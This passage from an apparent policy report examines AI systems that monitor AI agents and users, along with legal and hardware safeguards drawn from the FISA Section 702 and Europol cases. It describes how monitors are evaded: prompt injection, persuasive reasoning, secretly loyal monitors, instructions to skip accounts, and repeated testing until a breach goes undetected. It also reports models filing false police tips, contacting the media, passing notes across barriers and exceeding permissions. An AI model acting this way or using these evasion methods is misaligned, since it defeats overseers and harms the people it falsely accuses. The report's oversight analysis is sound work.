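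The amount of AI work to monitor is growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to Britain's prime minister on 30 November 2026, drawing partly on developers' own figures. It reported that the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems.

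People can also be too slow, as OpenAI's responders were after the 19 July alarm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called in August for real-time oversight of frontier models, warning that detection after an incident won't be enough.

Frontier AI agents are now typically monitored by other frontier AI agents, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and notes that developers often build these monitors from their own models.

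### Where a human still decides

In the layered screening described earlier, an automated flag goes to a second model, then to a human reviewer, and finally leads to an action. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that a detection can trigger either an automated safeguard or a human review, so the system can sometimes act before a person has reviewed the case.

| Step | A company's own agents | A chatbot's users |
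|---|---|---|
| First flag | Software | Software |
| Second look | A more capable model | A reasoning model, in some cases |
| Review | **A person** reads some cases, often afterwards | **A person** reads the flagged conversation |
| Action | Software may stop the agent at once; **people** decide on repairs | **People** decide whether to ban the account or call the police |

The difference is justified because stopping an agent by mistake usually wastes a few hours of computing, and someone can restart it. A person should decide whether to send the police because nobody can undo a visit.

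Human review of internal agents is limited. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), Anthropic's staff read roughly thirty summaries a week, and OpenAI's AI monitor covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic but delivers its results about 30 minutes later. By the time a risk score arrives, the agent's code may already be in use.

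People exercise much of their judgement when they set the system up, by choosing what the software looks for and how suspicious a case must be before a person sees it. If a monitor flags 3,000 cases a week and staff can read thirty, the monitor's assessment is in effect final for the other 99%. People can also make decisions much later. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, flags raised during training feed into decisions about whether to continue or modify that training.

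### An inspector that forgets

An operator can erase what an AI monitor has read, which could give it a large advantage over a human one. Suppose two rival countries agree not to train AI models to attack power grids. To check, an inspector would have to read the other side's training data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. A human inspector would remember those secrets, but an AI inspector could run on a sealed computer, read everything, and output only "breach" or "no breach". Both sides could then watch the operator wipe the machine.

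The same method could protect ordinary people's privacy. A model could check a million private conversations for plans to make a bomb without staff reading the 999,990 or so that contain no such plans.

Scher and Thiergart think an AI system trusted by both sides would be very useful because it could verify complex facts without leaking sensitive information, but only if AI technology develops favourably. At least four things would have to be true for this to work.

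Both sides need to be sure which AI model is doing the monitoring and that nobody has altered it. But a country that has a copy of the monitoring model can test thousands of ways to hide a breach until it finds one that works.

**The output is narrow.** A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but each well-chosen question can halve the number of possibilities, so 33 questions are enough to single out one person among 8 billion (2^33 is about 8.6 billion). The parties therefore have to fix the wording and number of questions in advance. Otherwise, an operator could use the inspector to identify the author of an anonymous letter without seeing any messages.

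Reading a document doesn't change a model's weights unless someone later trains it on what it read, so erasing an AI inspector means destroying the documents it received, its working notes and any logs. An empty disk doesn't prove that no copy exists elsewhere, so the hardware has to prevent copies from leaving. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

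When an AI model on a sealed computer does the inspecting, the country under inspection supplies the data, so it can leave out the incriminating part. A human inspector might notice a locked door, but the model can analyze only the files it receives.

Deletion also creates a problem for the accused, who cannot question an AI inspector that the operator erased after it reported a breach. One remedy is for the accused to keep a sealed copy of the data, so that a court can run the same model on it again or try a different one. A court can't repeat a human's inspection in this way, because the inspector can't return to their state of mind before the visit.

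An AI inspector that met all four conditions would expose less than a human one. Most of today's AI monitors fall far short of those conditions, because the company that runs them keeps the logs and can change the questions at any time.

### How AI monitors fail

A second monitor helps only if it catches what the first one missed. In a simulated security test by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the logs in which a related model, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Adding a second monitor that independently missed the same share would reduce the combined miss rate to 3.6% (0.19 × 0.19), but adding one that missed exactly the same logs would leave it at 19%.

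AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full written reasoning, and AISI said this restriction made its tests less effective.

Monitors bought from different companies may still miss the same cases. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that models often got the same test items wrong, but mainly because those items were hard. After an adjustment for difficulty, the typical correlation between two models' errors fell to about zero, and models from the same developer didn't form clear groups. This eases the worry that models share hidden weaknesses, but several monitors may all miss a case that is hard to spot. A smaller test of ten models found a slight remaining tendency to fail together, and severely conflicting instructions made joint failures about four times as common.

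Monitors can also be manipulated, because they read text that may come from an attacker. In AISI's test, the share of violations the monitor missed rose from 19% to 51% when it could read the other model's full written reasoning as well as its actions. Nobody has published the number of logs or explained the change, but a plausible excuse in the reasoning could have this effect, much as Claude's did in the PyPI case. Written reasoning does help monitors in other settings, so this result doesn't justify always withholding it.

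An attacker can also hide instructions in the material a monitor reads. A tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan found that such instructions took over models within 15 attempts at rates from 2.3% to 94.3%, depending on the model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tracker tested agents in general, not monitors. But if a monitor had an independent 2.3% chance of failing at each of 100 sites, the chance of at least one failure would be about 90% (1 − 0.977^100).

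Human reviewers can stop checking properly without noticing. Help Net Security describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI developer. An agent hands over its code with its own account of what it did, and reviewers tend to accept that account. Staff also remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and each removal looks sensible at the time. The researchers worked from public documents, so they identified ways oversight could weaken but didn't measure how often it does.

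A monitor that can contact the authorities might report someone falsely. Claude's invented murder tip in Philadelphia shows that a model can send police false evidence without being asked. In 2025 Anthropic reported that in tests, Claude Opus 4 frequently took drastic steps, such as emailing the media and law enforcement, when it had evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and had been told to act boldly. Someone who wanted a rival investigated could plant forged documents where such an agent would find them.

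The most serious failure would be deliberate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, defines a secretly loyal AI system as one that appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. A secretly loyal monitor could flag a minister's critics and ignore the minister's friends. Outsiders would see only the alarms it raised, not the cases it ignored, and most of those alarms might be accurate.

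A cruder method needs no special training. Whoever writes the monitor's instructions adds a line telling it to skip certain accounts. An auditor who can read the instructions will find that line, but a loyalty trained into the model is much harder to find.

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to build a sophisticated secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work. They expected it to become easier as AI took over AI development and fewer people saw each change. That shift has begun. According to AISI's letter, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a secretly loyal model could build the same loyalty into its successors.

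### Models that are harder to oversee

Even an honest, capable monitor needs evidence. In December 2026, AISI reported that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

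In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers including Pachocki also predict that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) points out that models may be getting safer at the same time. That makes the loss of monitorability easier to overlook, because fewer alarms could mean better behaviour or weaker monitoring.

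Experts disagree about how much this matters. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, drew on interviews with 25 experts. It found that existing oversight methods largely worked well for the AI systems of the time, but that their foundations were likely to erode. The experts disagreed partly over whether watching a model's actions and blocking dangerous ones would be enough to prevent harm if nobody could follow its reasoning.

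### Surveillance without the staff

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 people in the country. It also had about twice as many informers. At the same ratio, the United States would need around 1.9 million full-time employees. Each would have to agree to do the work, and any of them might talk about it.

Some people in such jobs do refuse. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said publicly that they would no longer take part in surveillance of Palestinians. Edward Snowden could expose the NSA's programmes because the agency needed contractors like him to run its systems.

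Davidson and colleagues regard this human reluctance as a crucial check on power throughout history. Their examples include the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The third official in line dismissed him, so refusal doesn't always stop an order. But the refusals made the order public and politically damaging, and Nixon resigned ten months later.

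AI could remove much of this check. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that large undertakings have always needed many people, who had to be persuaded that the work was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader with a large enough AI workforce would have far fewer people to persuade.

The full coup that Davidson and colleagues describe requires AI far beyond that of 2025, including robots that can replace soldiers. Surveillance requires much less, because existing models can already read messages, summarise them and rank their senders, and a few engineers could run such a system for a whole country. A government may therefore be able to replace human monitors, who can refuse orders, sooner than it can replace soldiers, although it would still need police officers to make arrests.

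An AI system could in principle refuse too. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026), researchers sent ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, and it gave substantive help with 33. It helped with six of the seven requests about infrastructure, such as camera networks, but only two of the seven about automated systems that track people with little human review. The researchers think requests phrased as ordinary technical tasks attract less suspicion.

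The 60% figure applies only to those 55 requests. The researchers didn't design them as a representative sample, and some could have innocent purposes. They tested one chatbot, between March and May 2026, and relied mainly on one person's judgement of the answers. They didn't check how much of the same help a web search would give. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a chatbot to refuse as a reluctant officer might. Even a model that did refuse would be a weak safeguard against the people who control it, because they could retrain it or switch to another.

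Even so, power may stay distributed. 80,000 Hours notes that competition could leave many groups with equally capable AI, and that almost everyone, including most powerful people, would be worse off if one group took control. Citizens and journalists could also use AI to watch the government.

Some supporters of worldwide AI monitoring also acknowledge the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for countries to build the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development. It rates the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war under this plan as low, but the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium.

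### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Having a person make the final decision, the usual answer to these worries, works only if that person would sometimes decide differently from the machine. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, suggest that people often go along with the machine instead.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students without it. Students also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

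Experience makes people less likely to follow an AI system's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't protect them fully. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

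However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

A reviewer of AI alarms has less to go on than a radiologist, who sees the whole image. The reviewer may see only a summary that another model wrote, and never sees the cases that the monitor missed. Reviewers could also fall into habits that depend on how often the alarms are right. In the earlier example, a reviewer could easily get used to approving alarms about high-risk agent runs, since ten out of eleven were right, and could get used to dismissing alarms about users, since only one in 10,000 was.

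Companies can make human review more than a formality. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. A company could show reviewers the original evidence before the model's verdict, give them enough time to read it, and secretly mix in cases whose right answer it already knows. It could also publish how often reviewers overrule the monitor and how often they are right to do so.

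These measures help when a reviewer is tired or too trusting, but they do little when a government chooses its reviewers for their loyalty. Such a government would need only thirty loyal reviewers, who are much easier to find than the Stasi's 91,000 officers.

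## Rules and technical limits that keep monitoring to its purpose

A government can pick reviewers who won't resist it, so the limits on monitoring have to bind whoever runs the system and leave them as little as possible to misuse. Legal limits set out what the operator may do with the data, while technical limits restrict even an operator who ignores the law.

Much of the evidence on how well legal limits work comes from Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises the programme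 a year at a time.

### Limits on use

A closed list of purposes names everything the system may be used for and forbids the rest. For a shared AI monitoring system, the list could contain the five threats described earlier. A ministry would then be barred from asking the system's analysts to look for tax evaders. The list fails if its entries are vague. A strike could count as a "threat to public security", but not as "an AI agent entering a computer system without the system owner's permission".

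A ban on reuse bars everyone who later receives the data from using it for another purpose. It works best if courts also refuse evidence obtained in breach of the ban, because otherwise detectives risk little by breaking it. Police can still get around the ban by using a forbidden tip to learn where to look, then finding the same fact in a permitted way. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from intercepts and told agents to recreate the investigative trail by other means.

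If analysts need a warrant to identify someone, they work with account numbers until a judge lets them attach a name, which stops them from browsing for people they already dislike. In November 2026 a US appeals court considered an order that LinkedIn hand over 18 months of journalists' records so the government could trace a leak. TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records* reports that the journalists had published nearly 1,000 stories in that time, fewer than 5% of which appeared related to the leak. The appeals court told the lower court to narrow the order but didn't cancel it, according to Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*.

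That case also shows how warrants can fail. A judge had approved the broad order, and it was narrowed only because LinkedIn chose to challenge it. The journalists couldn't challenge it themselves because another order barred LinkedIn from telling them about it.

The body that detects incidents should also be separate from the body that punishes people for them. In US aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential safety reports, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. With this separation, analysts gain nothing from turning a weak signal into a case. It offers little protection, however, if both bodies answer to the same minister or if staff informally give names to the enforcement body.

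### Checks on the operator

An independent audit requires the system to record every search, who made it and why, so that outsiders can examine a sample. Audits can catch a careless abuser quickly. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency (NSA) described a 2005 case in which a man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day of access. A review of the search records found this four days later.

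Audits can't catch improper searches if the software doesn't log them as searches. In February 2025 the US Justice Department told the surveillance court that an FBI tool called the "participants filter" had run searches that nobody had properly counted. The FBI switched it off in March and later restored it with changes, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre despre modul în care sunt supravegheați*. In March 2026 the court objected to filters that still let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons and records. It reportedly held that narrowing a set of results to one American's messages counts as a search of that person.

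Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that searches through such filters could escape both the auditors and the annual public count. Eight days after the court's ruling, an official fact sheet reported 98.9% FBI compliance on searches for Americans, a figure that can't cover searches nobody logged.

Published statistics let outsiders notice when a system grows. The US government has issued ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025* and its predecessors every year since 2014. The FBI made 2,964,643 searches for Americans in 2021, according to The Record. About 1.9 million of them came from one investigation into foreign hacking, so the sharp fall the following year partly reflects the end of a single case. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives the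 later totals:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The fall since 2022 probably reflects real restraint, because Congress and the court both tightened the rules. But nobody outside the government can say how much of it came from moving searches into filters that aren't counted. For an AI monitoring system, the auditor should therefore define what counts as a search, and the operator shouldn't be able to change the definition.

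Notice means telling people afterwards that someone examined their data, and an appeal lets them challenge what followed. Together they would give users a clear way to contest mistakes when AI companies refer them to the police, which they now lack. Immediate notice could ruin a genuine investigation, so most systems allow a delay, but the delay can become permanent. The LinkedIn ruling suggests a compromise under which LinkedIn should be allowed to tell one government-vetted lawyer for the news outlet, unless prosecutors can justify the full restriction.

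An expiry date forces legislators to vote again on a monitoring system, when they can review its record. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension. Collection continued, however, because the law allows it until the court's annual authorisation ends (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*), which will be in March 2027. The director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

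When an AI monitoring law expires, every permission granted under it should therefore expire too. Legislators should vote on renewal in a separate bill. Senator Mark Warner thinks Section 702 can be renewed in 2026 only as part of a larger bill, but reform groups object that this would prevent a real vote on requiring warrants.

### Two overseers

The surveillance court has had some success. It identified the problem with the filters and ordered the government to rebuild them. But in the same ruling it authorised another year of collection, so the agencies lost little by breaking the rules.

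The public hasn't been able to judge the ruling either. Federal law required the government to publish it, or a summary, by 13 September. The privacy group EPIC says publication was 72 days overdue when it sued. In April, Senator Ron Wyden had asked how Congress could renew the law when, according to press reports, the government was appealing against the ruling and nobody knew which reforms the law needed (Congressional Record, 2026).

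Europe has a clearer example of an overseer that did its job but did not prevail. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, found that the EU's police agency, Europol, was storing large files on people with no established link to crime. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to sort new material within six months of receiving it and delete whatever it couldn't link to crime. Europol had a year to deal with its existing files.

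In June 2022, before that year was up, the EU changed the law so that Europol could keep much of the old material. The Supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul the change. In 2023, the court ruled that the Supervisor wasn't entitled to bring the case and dismissed it without deciding whether the change was lawful.

Both overseers had enough access to find the abuse, but neither could make the remedy last. An overseer of AI monitoring would need the power to suspend the monitoring system, or at least the part that broke the rules, until the operator fixes it.

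### Holding less data

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standardised incident reports use coded categories and avoid narrative text. The hospital's report might then consist of "booking agent, exceeded permissions, health sector, treatment missed". An analyst could not use it to read staff instructions or patients' names.

Codes that are too detailed can still reveal who was involved. Five questions with ten possible answers each allow 100,000 combinations, so many of 1,000 reports would have a unique combination. A report coded "Frontier developer, hacking test, victim an AI platform, July 2026" plainly refers to OpenAI. But if codes are too coarse, they hide important differences, such as whether an agent deceived its operator or just misread an instruction.

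A deletion schedule destroys records automatically after a set time unless a named investigation needs them. It stops a future government from inheriting an archive of everyone's conversations. But a short schedule can destroy the evidence of an incident that takes months to find, as Anthropic's January break-in did. A court can also suspend deletion, as one did with ChatGPT users' chats. A sensible arrangement would keep developers' full logs of their own high-risk tests for several years, keep coded reports at the shared body, and delete ordinary users' conversations much sooner.

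Some records have to stay readable, but splitting the key among several people prevents any one of them from opening the records alone. Suppose five people hold parts of a key and any three can unlock a file. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to a request, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9%. The file can still be unlocked if two holders are ill. But if one government appoints all five, their decisions aren't independent and the calculation is of little use.

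In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip to encrypt phone calls while giving the authorities a way in. The government planned to split each chip's key between two agencies, but this was a weak safeguard because both belonged to the executive branch. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites worries about privacy and weak security among the reasons hardly anyone adopted the chip. For an international AI monitoring system, the key holders would have to include people appointed by rival governments, courts or civil society groups.

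Sharing the key protects stored files, and the monitoring itself can also be divided. *Sharing The Secret* (2026) proposes splitting the monitor among several parties, who learn only whether a system has kept or broken a rule, not the data behind the answer. For example, to hide the number 7, a computer can give one party 52 and another 55, and tell both to drop the hundreds when they add. Either number alone reveals nothing about the 7, but together they make 107, which becomes 7. If the parties collude, they can reconstruct all the data.

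### Hardware that reports one fact

Inspectors checking compliance with an agreement on AI training need to know something about a data centre's work, but they don't need to see the model or its users' conversations. With a technique called Confidential Computing, both sides read and approve a checking program. The chip then runs it on encrypted data and releases only an answer such as "pass" or "fail", signed so that the inspectors know which program produced it. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy non-profit.

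Separate devices could do similar work by recording traffic between chips. The inspected country would worry that such devices could also be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that all sides use the same simple, openly published design, scan the devices before installing them, take a random sample apart, and physically limit how much data can leave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to gather evidence of undeclared work without needing a processor that both sides trust.

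O'Gara and colleagues would also limit inspectors to monitoring large clusters of advanced AI chips, exempting gaming chips and ordinary computers. The monitored chips would disclose only specified data and reject any update to the monitoring that several countries hadn't approved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a cheaper proposal that uses information cloud companies already hold. The companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

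The more ambitious hardware isn't ready. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. Meters built into chips could take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common. Existing security features also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break the security of a certified Intel module. They also cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this type. Some hardware flaws can be fixed only by replacing the chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

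Ansari argues that such hardware should be designed to show evidence of tampering, as the seals on nuclear material do, because nobody can guarantee that tampering is impossible. Inspectors would still have to visit to check the seals.

Even secure hardware can give a wrong answer if the check calls for judgement. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that can prove which AI judge assessed an action, what it was shown and what it answered. This doesn't prove that the judge was right, so somebody has to test the judge to find out.

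### Publishing trends without exposing anyone

A monitoring body must publish figures for the public to hold it to account, but exact figures can reveal individual cases. If a table shows four hospital incidents for March, then five after one more hospital reports, anyone who knows which hospital that was can work out that it reported one incident.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise to prevent this. A method M of producing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

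Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

Adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy.

For a simple count, one record changes the true answer by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε is enough. This noise is usually small and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its standard deviation is √2/ε. At ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, the standard deviation is about 2.8, and the noise falls between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time.

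Suppose agents at hospitals cause 120 incidents in one quarter and 180 in the next. With noise added, the published figures might be 117 and 184, which still clearly show the increase. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular incident is in the data, the published count can raise that to at most about 62%, even if they know every other record, because it can multiply the odds by no more than e^0.5, or about 1.65.

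The same property makes the method useless for investigating a single incident. An investigator needs to know which account an agent used and what it did when, but differential privacy is designed to give much the same results whether or not the incident happened. With noise of 2.8, a count of 0 is almost impossible to tell from a count of 1. The body therefore needs to keep noisy statistics for the public separate from exact case files, which investigators can open only with a warrant and several keys.

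The method also works poorly when counts are small. If the body divides 120 incidents among 60 categories, the average category holds two, which is less than the noise. Pustozerova and colleagues give this as another reason to keep categories fairly broad. Repeated questions also weaken the protection. The average of 100 separately noised answers to the same question has a standard deviation of only 0.28, so the body has to limit how many answers it gives or reuse the same noisy one.

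The calculation above adds only enough noise to hide one incident. To hide everything about a company with up to ten incidents, the noise has to be ten times larger, with a standard deviation of about 28. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, that much noise could obscure the figures people most want to see.

### Four attempts at abuse

The table gives rough judgements of how well each safeguard would work against four kinds of abuse. "Limits" means the abuser gets less, and a dash means the safeguard does little or nothing.

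| Safeguard | New government widens the purposes | Insider searches for a rival | Member state mines reports for secrets | Dominant company shapes thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed purposes, ban on reuse | Slows | Forbids | Forbids | – |
| Warrant to identify a person | Slows | Stops | – | – |
| Separate detection and punishment | Slows | Limits | – | – |
| Independent audit | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes some | – |
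| Notice and appeal | Exposes | Exposes | – | Helps those it penalises |
| Published statistics | Exposes | – | – | Shows who bears the cost |
| Expiry date | Forces a vote | – | – | Reopens the question |
| Coded categories, deletion | Limits | Limits | Limits | – |
| Several parties' keys | Stops, if outsiders hold some | Stops, without collusion | Limits | – |
| Hardware with one agreed output | Limits | Limits | Limits | – |
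| Differential privacy | – | – | Limits | – |

A new government that wanted to add "extremism" to the list of purposes would first have to change the law. It would inherit coded reports about AI systems and very few old conversations, and key holders abroad could refuse to decrypt those conversations. But with a legislative majority, it could order domestic companies to start collecting more. The safeguards would delay this, make it visible, and protect people whose data had already been deleted.

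Misuse by insiders is the easiest to stop, provided the system logs every search. FBI staff have searched Section 702 data for a member of the House Intelligence Committee, according to The Record, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. With a split key, someone searching for a political rival would have to give two other people a reason. Requiring a warrant for each name would also make it much harder to search for 19,000 people.

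A member state looking for secrets would probably behave like an honest participant. Suppose the body publishes a category only when it contains at least five reports. The state could file four invented reports in a narrow category. If the category then appears with a count of five, exactly one other organisation has had that kind of incident. Adding noise to the published counts would weaken this type of attack, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn about. They also warn that an attacker could cause an incident at a competitor to force it to file a revealing report. Coded reports limit what the attacker learns, but a state that needs a detailed warning to protect its water supply will sometimes learn something it can use against others.

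Audits, warrants and encryption don't stop a dominant company from shaping the thresholds, because it can do so without breaking any rule or looking at anyone's data. Suppose it persuades regulators that every developer needs a monitoring centre that costs $20 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $100 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. The dominant company might also argue for a definition of "serious incident" that leaves out the failures its own agents tend to have.

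O'Gara and colleagues list procedures that would help a little, including public consultation on rules, consumer advocates inside the regulator and court review. Regulators could also publish who proposed each threshold and what it would cost companies of different sizes. Even then, the company with the most to gain may still give regulators the best-informed advice.

### Unknown threats and repealed limits

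One objection to strict limits is that they prevent the system from detecting new threats. A closed list contains only dangers that somebody has thought of, and few people drafting one in 2025 would have included agents in separate tests leaving each other notes. A report limited to fixed codes might have had no code for this behavior.

The rules can allow for this. A form can have an "other" category, with a short description that only a confidential custodian reads. An independent panel could add a new purpose that lapses after, say, 90 days unless legislators approve it. O'Gara and colleagues recommend reviewing the whole arrangement at least once a year. The list can also describe boundaries instead of methods, so that "an agent communicates across a barrier its operator set" covers the notes even if nobody predicted them.

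More data wouldn't have solved the main problem in 2026 either, because OpenAI's staff had already seen the notes and misjudged them. Limits on a shared international body don't stop a developer from studying its own tests as closely as it likes. But they might delay the discovery of a new kind of fraud that spreads through ordinary users' private conversations. O'Gara and colleagues raise the argument that preventive monitoring makes sense only for harms so great that no later penalty would be enough, and fraud wouldn't meet that test.

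The other objection is that those in power write these limits and can repeal them. Europol's case shows that this happens even with strong courts and an independent regulator. Putting the limits in a constitution or a treaty slows repeal, and giving other countries a veto over hardware changes slows it further. But a veto also lets one hostile government block an urgent repair, so emergency security fixes need a separate procedure that can't widen what the hardware reports.

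Of the limits on monitoring, deletion and minimal collection best survive repeal. When the EU changed the law for Europol, the old files still existed, so Europol could keep them. If Europol had never stored them, the new law could have applied only to data it collected afterwards, and each police force would have had to send its files again.
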